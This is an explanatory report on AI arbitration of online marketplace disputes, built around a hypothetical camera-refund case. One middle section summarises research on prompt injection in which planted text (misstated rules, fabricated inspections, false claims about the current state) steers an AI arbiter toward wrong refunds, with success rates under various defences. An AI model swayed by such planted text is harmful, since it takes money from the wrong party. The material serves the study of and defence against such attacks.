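A watermark is useful when a detector finds one, but its absence proves little. Other generators may not leave a mark that Google's detector recognises, and one of the Chinese merchants said that removing the watermark defeated the shop's detection tool. Finding a watermark doesn't prove fraud either, because an honest buyer might use an AI editor to brighten a dark photograph of real fungus. Metadata is easy to forge, and a web search cannot find a newly generated picture. In a 2023 study cited by Zhang, He and colleagues, people recognised AI-generated images with about 61% accuracy, when guessing would give about half.

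Live video is harder to fake, particularly if the instructions are unpredictable. The platform could ask the camera buyer to tilt the lens under a lamp and then show the serial number without stopping the recording. One platform worker said people with fake evidence usually could not produce extra pictures and videos. Better video generators will make that less true, and fraudsters can already feed prepared footage into a phone in place of live video from its camera. Another interviewee said most customers declined to film themselves opening a parcel. A buyer who refuses may be committing fraud, but may also have an old phone, have already opened the box, or not want to film at home.

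Requiring live video from claimants can deprive honest buyers of more money than it prevents in fraud. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that 20 of 1,000 claims for $400 each rest on fake photographs, and that the requirement stops 15 of them but makes 10% of honest claimants give up. The platform would prevent $6,000 of fraud, but 98 honest buyers would lose a total of $39,200.

A detector could reduce the number of buyers asked for a video. If it catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine pictures, it will flag 18 fakes and 49 genuine photographs. Refusing all 67 claims would be a bad policy, since nearly three quarters of them are honest. If the platform instead asks only those 67 buyers for a video, and they respond as before, it stops 13 or 14 fakes and loses about five honest buyers. The detector is therefore much more useful for choosing whom to ask than for deciding who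 is lying. The platform should also run the seller's photographs through it, and tell anyone flagged why it is asking for more evidence.

For a camera, unlike a durian, the best evidence is the item itself. A generated photograph achieves little if the buyer has to send the camera back. But the Chinese merchants also reported return fraud, in which buyers sent back counterfeits or, after the platform had refunded them, had the carrier redirect the parcel to them. A serial number recorded before the sale would expose a swapped camera, and the platform can hold the $400 until the parcel arrives. The arbiter still would not know whether the fungus grew before or after delivery. A repair shop might be able to determine that, but its fee could use up much of the refund.

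### Claims outside a party's authority

Prompt injection is text placed in a submission or document to steer the model that reads it. The familiar version is a command, such as "rule for the seller". *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, November 2026) proposed a definition based on authority instead of wording. Under this definition, a text is an attack if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine, even if it contains no command.

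In their example, a marketplace asks an AI agent to resolve a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the order record. The record authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence puts the refund at $1,074.99. The buyer's figure is prompt injection because the marketplace has said that the order record decides the amount. If the marketplace had asked only for the buyer's stated reason for wanting a refund, a false claim of damage would be ordinary misinformation, because the buyer is the right source for that answer. The agent would need other evidence to find out that the claim was untrue.

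The researchers, who work at Amazon, built 90 cases on this principle: 31 marketplace disputes, with the rest involving office work and software projects. In each case they kept the task and the harmful result fixed and varied the way the planted text supported that result. The text could contain an open demand for the outcome, a misstated rule, a prediction of a bad consequence, a denial that another option existed, a reinterpretation of a true figure, or a false claim about the current situation. They ran 1,433 attacks on each of five models: DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

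The attacks produced the harmful result 17.0% of the time without a defence and 15.4% of the time with a tool policy, which restricts the actions an agent may take. This defence is suited to attacks that divert an agent to a different task, such as emailing private files to a stranger. But an agent that settles disputes has to be able to issue refunds, and a policy that permits refunds will usually permit one for the wrong amount.

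Another defence searches incoming text for manipulation and deletes it before the agent reads it. It cut the success rate of openly stated demands from 15.0% to 2.4%. False interpretations of what the agent observed still succeeded 9.5% of the time, and false claims about the current state 12.1%. In two models examined more closely, the filter completely removed 78–85% of the open demands but only 26–34% of the attacks using false observations or states. These attacks read like evidence, and an arbiter couldn't decide a dispute if the filter deleted everything that resembled evidence.

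The marketplace cases show the gap more sharply. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged across the five models.

| What the planted text does | No defence | Tool policy | Detection and removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands an outcome | 8.0 | 9.3 | 1.3 |
| Misstates the rule | 15.4 | 17.1 | 5.6 |
| Predicts a bad consequence | 7.1 | 10.6 | 1.0 |
| Denies that another option exists | 19.3 | 15.4 | 3.6 |
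| Reinterprets a true observation | 7.9 | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| Misstates the current facts | 17.4 | 17.7 | 16.7 |
| Combines several of these | 20.0 | 21.9 | 12.3 |
| All attacks | 12.7 | 13.6 | 6.4 |

Detection and removal halved the overall rate but did almost nothing against two of the single methods, observations and current facts. Each attack ran only once per model, so small differences, such as the tool policy's slightly worse total, may be chance. A marketplace that tested its arbiter only with open demands would see a rate of 1.3% and wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

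One case resembles the dispute over the $400 camera. A buyer reports that a used camera costing $2,799.99 takes about 8 pictures a second instead of the 20 in the listing. The platform's policy counts such measurements as objective evidence, and the seller adds text to its own test results to get the refund refused. Without a defence, the 12 versions of this text that each used a single method succeeded in 8 of 60 runs. A plain demand to refuse the refund worked on none of the five models, while a made-up inspection by an independent service centre worked on three.

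That fictitious inspection is also forged evidence, so authority and honesty are not always easy to separate. Two people reviewed the 111 cases in the original design. They agreed 84.7% of the time on whether a case met the authority condition, their lowest agreement on any of the three conditions. The researchers revised or dropped the cases that failed, but disputes on a real platform won't have been screened this way.

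These rates will soon be out of date. Models newer than the five tested already exist, and 11.1% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 20.6% against the older Sonnet 4. On the other hand, the attackers planted their text once and could not refine it from one dispute to the next, as a repeat player could.

### Ranking sources by what each may decide

An arbiter can use the same idea of authority as a defence. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues wrote prompts that told the agent which sources to trust on which questions. In the marketplace version, policies outrank what the parties say about procedure, verified data outranks their assertions about the same facts, and the listing at the time of sale defines what the seller promised. Across all 90 cases, these prompts cut the attack success rate from 17.0% to 8.9%, and the agents still completed 99.3% of tasks when there was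 no attack. A generic ranking that did not name the sources cut the rate only to 12.8%. The researchers warn that these results may overstate how well the defence works, because the prompts state the same principles they used to build the cases.

A defensive prompt works only if the model follows it. A stricter defence, called CaMeL, tracks where each value came from and lets the agent take consequential ones, such as an amount or a recipient, only from trusted fields. An adapted version cut successful attacks to 1.3%, but the agents then completed only 13.3% of tasks even without an attack, and 5.8% in the marketplace. An arbiter with that marketplace completion rate would leave about 94 in 100 disputes unresolved, too many to be useful.

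A more practical rule is to enforce authority strictly where a reliable record exists and leave the rest to judgment. Amounts and rules should come only from records that no party can edit. In the camera dispute, the division might look like this.

| Question | What settles it | What the parties may add |
|---|---|---|
| How much did the buyer pay? | The payment record: $400 | Evidence that the record is wrong |
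| What did the seller promise? | The listing, saved at the moment of sale | Arguments about "works perfectly" and "sold as seen" |
| What does the guarantee cover? | The text in force on that day | Arguments about how to read it |
| When did the parcel arrive? | The carrier's record | Evidence that the record is wrong |
| Was there fungus on arrival? | The arbiter's judgment of the evidence | Photographs, video, a repair shop's report |
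| What does the buyer want? | The buyer's claim | Another offer from the seller |

The arbiter doesn't need to write a dollar figure. It can choose a full refund, a percentage or no refund, and ordinary software can calculate the payment from the $400 in the record. It can also pick a clause of the guarantee by number, and the software can insert the wording. If the buyer's claim mentions an additional $60 for repairs, that sentence stays in the file for both sides to read, but the software doesn't use the $60 to calculate the payment. The guarantee may still favour the platform that wrote it, which is a separate problem from a party misquoting it.

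This ranking doesn't establish whether the photograph of the fungus is genuine, so the arbiter still has to weigh the evidence. The most the arbiter can do is insist that third-party documents come directly from their source. A repair shop could upload its own report, or the platform could contact the shop to confirm it, instead of accepting a PDF from the party who benefits.

### When the record is wrong

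Platform records can contain mistakes. A courier may scan a parcel as delivered but leave it at the wrong house. If an order record omits an accessory the buyer paid for, a buyer who asks for more than the recorded amount is telling the truth. The platform also controls the records and may have money at stake, so "no party can edit" has to mean that the platform, too, cannot quietly change them after a dispute begins.

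An honest challenge to a record can look the same as a dishonest attempt to override it. In the Amazon example, the arbiter is right to ignore the buyer's figure of $1,074.99 because the benchmark guarantees that the record is correct, but real disputes come with no such guarantee. If the record were wrong, a filter that deleted the buyer's statement as an attack would silence the one person who had noticed the error. In the closer look at two models, the detection-and-removal defence redacted some legitimate material in 1–5% of runs.

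The parties therefore need a way to challenge a record without relying on the arbiter's reading of their submissions. They would name the entry, say what is wrong with it and attach supporting evidence. The record would change only if a person approved the correction or a separate source, such as a bank statement, confirmed it. The log should keep both the old entry and the new one.

Suppose the guarantee requires claims within three days of delivery, and the camera buyer files on a Friday. The carrier's record shows delivery on Monday, which makes the claim a day late. The buyer replies that the courier left the parcel with a neighbour, who brought it round on Wednesday. Accepting this unchecked would let any late buyer change the delivery date, but ignoring it could mean refusing a claim made in time. The platform should pause the case and ask the carrier for its delivery photograph and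 location. If these show the neighbour's door, a person can correct the entry and let the seller respond before the arbiter starts again from the corrected record.

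## How accurately AI decides disputes

After the platform closes the record in the camera dispute, the arbiter reaches a ruling in four steps. First, it identifies what the parties disagree about. They agree on the price and the wording of the listing, but not on whether the lens had fungus when it arrived. Second, the arbiter extracts the relevant facts from the photographs and messages. Third, it matches those facts to a term, such as "works perfectly" in the listing or "not as described" in the guarantee. Finally, it chooses a remedy, which could be the full $400, part of it or nothing.

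A mistake in an early step can cause mistakes in later ones. *DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that summarises a dispute under fixed headings and then weighs each side's arguments. In one car-insurance case, the summary listed the driver's valid licence among the insurer's arguments, although it supported the car's owner. The model marked the argument as weak and wrongly judged the insurer to be the weaker party.

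In another case, the summary was sound but the reasoning failed. Both sides agreed that floodwater had submerged the car. GPT-4o-mini decided that the insurer had no specific evidence that the owner had been careless, while a small model from Mistral treated the flooding itself as evidence. The insurer had won the real case. A single accuracy score would count the failure in each case as one wrong answer, though the two need different fixes.

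### What counts as the right answer

In a dispute over a camera, the lens either had fungus on arrival or didn't, even if the evidence can't settle which. But careful people may disagree about whether a camera with fungus still "works perfectly." Researchers usually avoid both problems by counting how often an AI reaches the same result as a human decider. This measure suits a platform that wants to replace its staff without changing its rulings, but it also gives a model credit for repeating the staff's mistakes.

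Human decisions are a good test of an AI's accuracy only if the humans agree with each other. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared models with 123 retired judges in two fictional criminal cases. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. The researchers measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence, which is a questionable standard because the judges disagreed about the right sentence.

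Experts can instead grade the answer itself. Stanford University (2026) describes a study in which law professors judged 3.5% of AI answers harmful to students' learning, compared with 12% of answers written by their peers. One of the researchers pointed out that two opposing arguments can both be good. This grading would show whether an arbiter reasons competently about "sold as seen", but an arbiter can argue well and still award the $400 to the wrong person.

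### Verdicts by 17 users

Some marketplaces ask their own users to decide disputes. The buyer and the seller take turns submitting text, pictures and videos. Then 17 anonymous users vote separately, and the platform moves the money according to the majority. Finding 17 available volunteers typically takes several days.

In *CyberJurors*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,000 of these cases into a benchmark called VerdictBench. Fourteen people who had served as jurors supplied the cases. Buyers submitted an average of 5.5 pieces of evidence and sellers 2.5, yet sellers won 62.6% of the cases. Longer text and more pictures did not visibly help either side. Sellers won most often in disputes over virtual goods and services (75.9%) and least often in disputes over digital devices and appliances (55.9%), the category that includes cameras.

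The jurors often disagreed. They were unanimous in 13.9% of cases and split nine to eight in 9.1%. In a nine-to-eight case, a juror picked at random agrees with the verdict only 53% of the time. The 14 volunteers matched the final verdict in 80.3% of the cases they reviewed, though this figure is slightly inflated because their own votes counted toward the verdicts. An AI meant to do one juror's work should therefore come close to 80%. It could do better, since a majority verdict is easier to predict than a single juror's vote.

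These verdicts reflect the norms of one marketplace's users. The jurors were not applying consumer law, and a camera buyer who lost by nine votes to eight might have been right about the fungus.

### Single models and the tilt toward buyers

Sun and colleagues tested the models on 2,005 cases. Sellers had won 1,258 of them, so an arbiter that ignored the evidence and always ruled for the seller would score 62.7%. Gemini 3 Pro, the best single model, scored 63.5%, which is about 16 more correct verdicts than that arbiter would get. GPT-5.2 scored 48.3%.

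Accuracy alone makes the better models look more useless than they were, because the always-seller rule never finds a buyer who deserves to win. Let s be the share of seller wins that a model matched and b the share of buyer wins. Sun and colleagues report the accuracy A and the average recall R, where

A = 0.627s + 0.373b and R = (s + b)/2.

Solving the two equations gives the last two columns below. AgentCourt is an earlier system that simulates a trial with opposing lawyers, and CyberJurors is the researchers' own simulation of a jury.

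| Decider | Verdicts matched | Seller wins matched | Buyer wins matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the seller | 62.7% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.3% | 45% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.1% | 46% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3, text only | 60.8% | 46% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat, text only | 63.4% | 48% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.5% | 53% | 81% |
| AgentCourt, text only | 66.7% | 76% | 52% |
| CyberJurors | 72.9% | 81% | 58% |

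Most of the single models could tell strong claims from weak ones to some degree, but they sided with buyers much more often than the human jurors did. Gemini 3 Pro ruled for the buyer in about 60% of cases, compared with 37% for the jurors. This preference for buyers was clearest when the jurors were nearly tied. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy differed by 66.5 percentage points between cases the buyer won by one vote and cases the seller won by one vote.

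Part of this tilt may arise because the prompt for the single models said that the dispute came from a second-hand marketplace but gave none of its rules. Without the platform's standard for normal wear, a model may judge a used camera as if a shop had sold it new. Buyers also provided more evidence, which could have an effect, though Sun and colleagues did not test for it. The jurors may also have been too hard on buyers, in which case a model that followed consumer law more closely than they did would lose points on VerdictBench.

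The pictures seem to have hurt more than they helped. Models given the pictures averaged 53.0%, while text-only models averaged 55.8%. The two groups contained different models, so the comparison is rough, but GPT-5.2-Chat without pictures scored 15 points higher than GPT-5.2 with them. Sun and colleagues think the models missed the important details because there were so many images. In a dispute over a worn hat, a Gemini model detected the yellowing but fabricated a claim that the hat was "97% new".

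These scores are already dated, because Google has since released Gemini 4, OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2. A stronger model may well handle 14 photographs better, but it would not necessarily lean less toward buyers, because greater ability doesn't give it information about what a particular marketplace's users consider fair.

### What structure and a jury add

CyberJurors runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that scored only 52.9% by itself. Each simulated juror works through four stages:

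1. It reads the text and writes down what each party wants and where they disagree.
2. It picks the piece of evidence most likely to matter, examines it closely, and repeats this up to three times for each party.
3. It compares the two sides' evidence, noting contradictions, strengths and weaknesses.
4. It gives a verdict with reasons.

In one case, a seller had filmed a vacuum cleaner charging normally before the sale. The buyer's video, filmed on receipt, showed a flashing light and a battery at 2%. The second stage is for finding that detail, and the third is for considering how both videos could be genuine. In the camera case, a juror would examine the close-up of the lens carefully before forming an opinion of the whole file.

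The system runs 17 such jurors, each with an invented background and temperament. They read a summary of the discussion and some of the others' reasons, then vote again, for up to three rounds, stopping early if more than 80% agree. They also receive precedents, which are general rules that a model drew from the human jurors' reasons in earlier cases.

Sun and colleagues added these parts one at a time on a separate set of 986 cases, of which sellers had won 62.8%.

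| System | Verdicts matched |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 54.2% |
| With the marketplace's rules | 58.8% |
| With four stages, choosing evidence once | 64.1% |
| With repeated selection of evidence | 67.3% |
| With 17 jurors | 70.2% |
| With precedents | 72.5% |

The first two versions did worse than always ruling for the seller. Most of the improvement came from giving a single juror the rules and a method, before voting was added. Because the researchers added each part to the earlier ones, the table does not show how well the precedents would work without the jury.

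The jury added just 2.8 points. By the arithmetic of Condorcet's theorem, 17 independent jurors who were each right 67.3% of the time would produce a correct majority in about 93% of cases. These jurors were copies of one model with different personas, so they mostly made the same mistakes. (GenLayer's voting validators at least run different models.)

Sun and colleagues present the discussion and precedents as a remedy for bias, but the full system favoured sellers. It matched 81% of seller wins and only 58% of buyer wins. In cases that the human jurors had decided eleven to six for the buyer, the simulated jurors found for the buyer 36.8% of the time before discussion and about 46% afterwards, so a buyer with a fairly good case would still have lost more often than not. One plausible cause is the jurors' prompt, which contains several rules that favour sellers, including a requirement that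 the buyer have "conclusive evidence".

The jury also uses many tokens, the small chunks of text or image that a model processes. For 100 cases, CyberJurors used 62.3 million, compared with 4.4 million for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.16 million for GPT-5.2-Chat. In a separate comparison, one juror using the four stages used 2.9 million tokens and scored 67.3%, while the 17-juror version used 49.7 million and scored 72.5%. The larger jury used 17 times the tokens to get about five more verdicts right per hundred. At a hypothetical price of $0.50 per million tokens, a full jury would cost about 31 cents per case and a single juror between one and two cents. Both amounts are negligible in a dispute over a $400 camera, but 31 cents may matter for a $3 fruit order.

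The split in the votes may be more useful than the extra accuracy. The simulated jury matched the human verdict 87.9% of the time when it voted 0–17, and about 67% of the time when it voted 3–14. A marketplace could let the system settle unanimous cases and send divided ones to a person.

### Insurance claims and domain names

DRAssist covers disputes that professionals decided. Pawar and colleagues used 104 car-insurance cases from India's national consumer commission and 351 disputes over internet domain names from the World Intellectual Property Organization. They left out insurance cases without a clear winner and domain-name cases in which the respondent never answered, so the test contained none of the defaults that marketplaces handle every day.

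Three small models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini) decided each case under three prompts. The first asked only for the stronger party. The second also asked for a ruling on each demand. The third required the model to label every argument strong or weak before choosing a winner.

In the insurance cases, where the insured party had won 66% of the time, the accuracy of a majority vote of the three models rose from 67% with the first prompt to 80% with the third. The gain was smaller in the domain name cases, where complainants had won 67% of the time and the best result was 73%. The models leaned toward the complainant, as they did on VerdictBench, though complainants in these cases are trademark owners rather than consumers. With the third prompt, Mistral's model chose the complainant in all but two disputes, and even the most balanced version correctly decided only 31% of the cases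 that the respondent had won.

Models did worse at deciding what the winner should get. On individual demands, the best accuracy was 63% in both sets, compared with 60% and 58% for giving every demand the more common answer. In the camera dispute, a model might correctly pick the buyer as the winner but get the choice between a $400 and a $150 refund wrong. VerdictBench cannot test this because its jurors could only pick a winner.

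There are two reasons to discount the higher DRAssist figures. First, the models helped produce the answers they were scored against. The winner in each insurance case came from a majority of the three models' summaries, and GPT-4o-mini labelled the demands after reading the decision. Second, the facts and arguments came from the decision, with the outcome removed. Judges tend to describe the facts in a way that fits the result they have reached, which makes the case easier to decide than it would have been from the original case file.

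### Disputed bets on Polymarket

Polymarket is a prediction market, where people bet on questions such as who will win an election. If users challenge a proposed result, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on it. In one market with over $200 million in trades, people bet on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit before July 2025. He appeared in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, without a tie. The token holders decided that he had not worn a suit, which angered many who had bet that he would.

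Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave 259 such disputes to five models that could search the web. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer was used. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the token holders in 89.6% of cases, Qwen Max in 89.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.0% and GPT-4o in 78.4%. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times in 96.1% of disputes.

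The models were much worse at predicting which markets would be disputed. They were given only the wording and dates of 1,098 markets, half of which users had later disputed. The best model classified 57% of them correctly, and GPT-4o 40%. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mostly from conflicting reports and unexpected events, not from badly written rules. A marketplace therefore shouldn't rely on an AI to spot every phrase, such as "sold as seen", that will cause an argument.

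The 89.6% is less impressive than it looks beside VerdictBench's 63.5%. The study gives no score for always choosing the most common outcome, so it is unclear how much better the models did than that. The researchers told the models to use only information from before the vote, but nothing else kept them from finding the result online. Whether the votes are a fair standard is also disputed. A few large token holders could sway a vote, and a model that disagreed with the result might then have been the fairer arbiter.

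An arbiter needs to be consistent, though consistency doesn't establish accuracy. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that some models changed their answer to identical legal questions up to half the time, even on the setting meant to minimise randomness. Posner and Saran summarise this work in the follow-up study described below.

### Models compared with judges

An experimenter can measure accuracy without treating human verdicts as the correct answers by writing a case in which the law points to one answer. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment that Spamann and Klöhn had run on 31 American federal judges. It simulated an appeal against a war-crimes conviction. The defendant was either remorseful or openly contemptuous of the tribunal, a difference meant to be legally irrelevant. An earlier decision supported either upholding or overturning the conviction.

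When the precedent favoured conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, but only 40% of the judges did. Overall, the judges responded to sympathy and not measurably to precedent, while GPT-4o did the reverse, much like the law students who had taken the same test. But GPT-4o often upheld convictions when the precedent favoured overturning them. It also worked from summaries of documents that were too long for it to read whole.

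Telling GPT-4o to be less rigid had little effect. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025) reports that the model would acknowledge the sympathetic facts but dismiss them as legally irrelevant, even when the prompt told it to consider sympathy. Posner and Saran had Claude write this summary and then edited it.

Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested GPT-5 on a more ordinary case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A passenger had suffered $750,000 of pain, disfigurement and similar harm in a car crash, and the question was whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska did not. Half the cases were set in Wyoming, where a fixed rule selects the law of the state where the accident happened. The other half were set in South Dakota, where a looser standard selects the law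 of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to be the state where both people lived.

GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Neither was swayed by which party was more sympathetic. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, but some older models that answer without working through the problem first did slightly worse than the judges. Because the 200 runs covered only eight versions of one case, they are not independent successes, though they do show that GPT-5 was consistent across those versions.

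Only 31% of the judges applied the cap, but 46% would have if they had followed the law. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges wanted a badly injured woman to receive full compensation. The judges avoided the cap more under the South Dakota standard, which leaves room for discretion, and some of those rulings may have been legitimate uses of it. Whether they were errors depends on what one thinks a judge's job is. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner asked in a lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?", after observing that law students also apply rules rigidly.

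More importantly for the camera dispute, the experimenters supplied settled facts, the relevant law and a written argument from each side, so the model mainly had to match facts to a rule. On VerdictBench, models had to work out the facts from photographs and guess the marketplace's customs, and the best one barely beat giving the same answer every time. GPT-5's perfect score with the facts supplied is therefore good evidence about the third step of a ruling but almost none about the second. The models in that experiment also had both sides' arguments and nobody to please, which helps explain why they resisted sympathy when models in one-sided chats so readily sided with the narrator.

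### Asking a model what a contract means

Judges have begun to ask models what words mean. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, Judge Kevin Newsom asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He wrote in a separate opinion that the answer was helpful, though the court decided the case on other grounds. Kieffaber (2025) calls that opinion the law's "Deep Blue moment", after the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess.

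Models are appealing for this work because they are trained on an enormous amount of ordinary writing. In research that Posner and Saran describe, Arbel and Hoffman asked several models about a royalty contract that mentioned "other affiliates". The models answered that the phrase covered companies that became affiliates after the contract was signed, which the parties had disputed in court. Arbel and Hoffman also converted phrases into numbers to measure how close they were, and found that "heavy rainfall" was closer to "flood" than "burst pipe" was.

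Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reject the idea that such answers are empirical evidence of what a legal text means. One practical objection is that the answer depends on the wording of the question, which the platform chooses. Waldon and colleagues, whom Posner and Saran cite in their follow-up, found that slight changes in wording often produced markedly different answers. "Does a camera with lens fungus work perfectly?" invites a no, while "Is a camera that takes photographs normally working perfectly?" invites a yes.

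The choice of model also matters. Rizner argues in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that choosing one is itself a legal judgment. Lawyers have long disagreed over whether a contract is a promise that people ought to keep or a choice between performing and paying for the loss. Rizner works for a company that sells legal software, but the point is sound, because a marketplace that switches models may change how it treats broken contracts even if its rules stay the same.

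### Two readings of "sold as seen"

A strict reading is a virtue when a term is clear, both parties could read it before the sale, and many people rely on it. If a guarantee allows 30 days for a claim, an arbiter that accepts a claim on day 31 from an eloquent buyer but refuses one from a clumsy writer treats the clumsy writer unfairly. Strictness also leaves less room for the platform's interests to influence a ruling. But a strict ruling is only as fair as the term it applies. GPT-5, which applied a damages cap strictly, would also enforce a three-day deadline that a marketplace wrote to avoid paying.

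Good faith requires more when the wording is ambiguous, when one party knew something the other could not discover, or when a literal reading would produce a result neither expected. Consumer law can override the wording altogether. Under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business cannot use "sold as seen" to escape its duty to supply goods that match their description and are of satisfactory quality. A private seller has no general duty about quality, but the goods must still match their description. In most American states, "as is" normally removes the warranties implied by law, but it does not easily cancel an express statement such as "works perfectly". The effect of "sold as seen" therefore depends on where the parties are and whether the seller is a business, so an arbiter has to know both.

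A strict reading of "sold as seen" could favour either side of the camera dispute. The seller will say the buyer accepted the camera in whatever condition it was in. The buyer can answer, just as literally, that the fungus inside the lens was not "seen", because nobody could see it in the listing's photographs. The guarantee is another problem for the seller. If it covers items "not as described" and has no exception for listings like this one, a strict reader who starts from the guarantee will ignore "sold as seen" and ask only whether "works perfectly" was true.

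A good-faith reader tries to give both phrases some meaning. "Works perfectly" is a promise that the camera takes good pictures, while "sold as seen" is a warning to expect scratches and worn paint. On this reading, a trace of fungus that never shows in a photograph might not justify a refund, but fungus that softens every picture would. It would also matter whether the seller knew about the fungus. A seller who had noticed it and photographed the lens from a flattering angle should not be able to rely on "sold as seen" at all.

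The rules that Sun and colleagues gave their simulated jurors mix the two approaches. Under these rules, some defects are normal in second-hand goods, and a phrase like "almost brand new" is not a false description merely because there is wear. There are exceptions for major quality problems and for obvious defects that the seller did not mention. Written descriptions also count for more than display pictures, which would help the buyer here. An arbiter using these rules would still have to decide whether fungus is a major problem in a $400 camera, and reasonable jurors could disagree.

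The arbiter can narrow that disagreement with evidence. It could ask the buyer for an ordinary photograph taken with the camera and the seller when they last looked through the lens against a light. If the photograph is visibly soft and the fungus was there at delivery, the buyer should win on either reading of the guarantee. If the photograph is sharp, the outcome depends on which reading applies, and the marketplace should have settled that in its published rules before the sale.

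## Testing an arbiter for impartiality

An arbiter that decided every case by tossing a coin would give buyers and sellers equal win rates but be useless to both. Equal win rates would suggest fairness only if both sides brought equally good cases, and there is no reason to expect that. The arbiter will see mostly weak claims if careful sellers refund obvious faults before anyone files, and mostly strong ones if the site is full of careless sellers. So sellers winning 62.6% of VerdictBench's cases is no evidence that its jurors favoured them.

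A tester has to separate the arbiter's behaviour from the merits of the cases. A swap test does this by running the same case twice with one irrelevant feature exchanged. A blind human panel independently judges who should have won, so the tester can count the arbiter's mistakes against each side. Repeat runs of an unchanged case show how much the rulings vary by chance.

### Swapping one feature

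For the camera dispute, a tester might prepare these pairs.

| Feature | The two versions | What could spoil the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The buyer's account comes first, or the seller's does | Changing who is labelled the claimant as well |
| Names | The seller signs as Peter Walsh or as Mohammed Iqbal | An old name left in a screenshot |
| Nationality | The buyer is Polish or Canadian | Changing the address too, which may change the law that applies |
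| Writing style | The claim is in fluent or halting English | A rewrite that adds or drops a fact |
| Account status | The seller has a gold badge or none | A badge that marks a business, which has extra legal duties |
| Who pays | The marketplace or the seller bears the refund | A guarantee whose terms depend on who pays |

The last swap checks for one way platform bias can enter. If the arbiter has no information about who pays, the tester can instead compare its decisions under the platform's real prompt with those under a plain one.

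The simplest result is the flip rate, the share of N cases in which the ruling f changes between the original record Rᵢ and the swapped record Rᵢ′:

F = (1/N) × the number of cases where f(Rᵢ) ≠ f(Rᵢ′).

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 past cases with the buyer first, then reruns them with the seller first, and 90 rulings change, a flip rate of 9%. In 60 of those cases the party that came first won both times, and in the other 30 the party that came second did. Coming first therefore raised a party's chance of winning by (60 − 30)/1,000, or 3 percentage points.

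McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, ignores the 910 unchanged rulings and asks whether the others split evenly. Its statistic is

(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10.

If order had no systematic effect, a value at least this large would occur only about 0.2% of the time (p ≈ 0.002). A test with only 100 cases could easily miss this tilt, because with the same proportions (six changes one way and three the other) the statistic would be 1 and p about 0.32.

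A tester should report the flip rate and the net effect separately. If the 90 changes had split 45 each way, the net effect would have been zero, even though 90 rulings changed with the order of the files.

### Order effects in recent models

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments in hard appeal cases. The table shows six of their 20 model set-ups. The p-value applies only to whether the model favoured one position.

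| Model | Rulings that changed | First party won | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.2% | 51.3% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17.2% | 50.9% | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 18.1% | 43.5% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning | 24.1% | 56.9% | 0.04 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35.4% | 35.3% | below 0.001 |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 57.8% | 51.3% | 0.74 |

GPT-5 nano and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same net effect, but reversing the order changed more than half of GPT-5 nano's rulings, while deciding by coin toss would have changed about half. Human judges had split on these cases, so routine marketplace claims should produce fewer changes.

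Models that compare two pieces of writing also often change their verdict when the order is swapped. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models compared pairs of summaries, and swapping the order changed between 24% and 53% of verdicts when the model had to pick a winner. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight models compared AI answers containing advertising, and swapping the order changed 31.4% of verdicts on average and at least 24.4% for every model. Which position a model favors, and how strongly, depends on the model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small study of 29 questions, GPT-4o-mini chose the first answer 72% of the time and GPT-4.1-mini 59%. A marketplace that changes models therefore has to test the new one for order effects.

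If an arbiter can order a partial refund, the test should count partial changes in the award separately from full reversals. The study of summaries separates full reversals from pairs where the model declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. In the camera dispute, a change from $400 to nothing is a reversal, while a change from $400 to $150 should be recorded separately, with the difference in dollars.

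A flip also suggests that the verdict in that particular case is unreliable. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four models agreed with the reference answer on 60–69% of the pairs whose verdict stayed the same when the order was swapped, but on only 47–51% of those whose verdict flipped, about what guessing would achieve. A marketplace could run every live claim in both orders and send those with conflicting verdicts to a person. That would double the arbiter's running costs, which are small compared with $400.

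### Names, credentials and writing style

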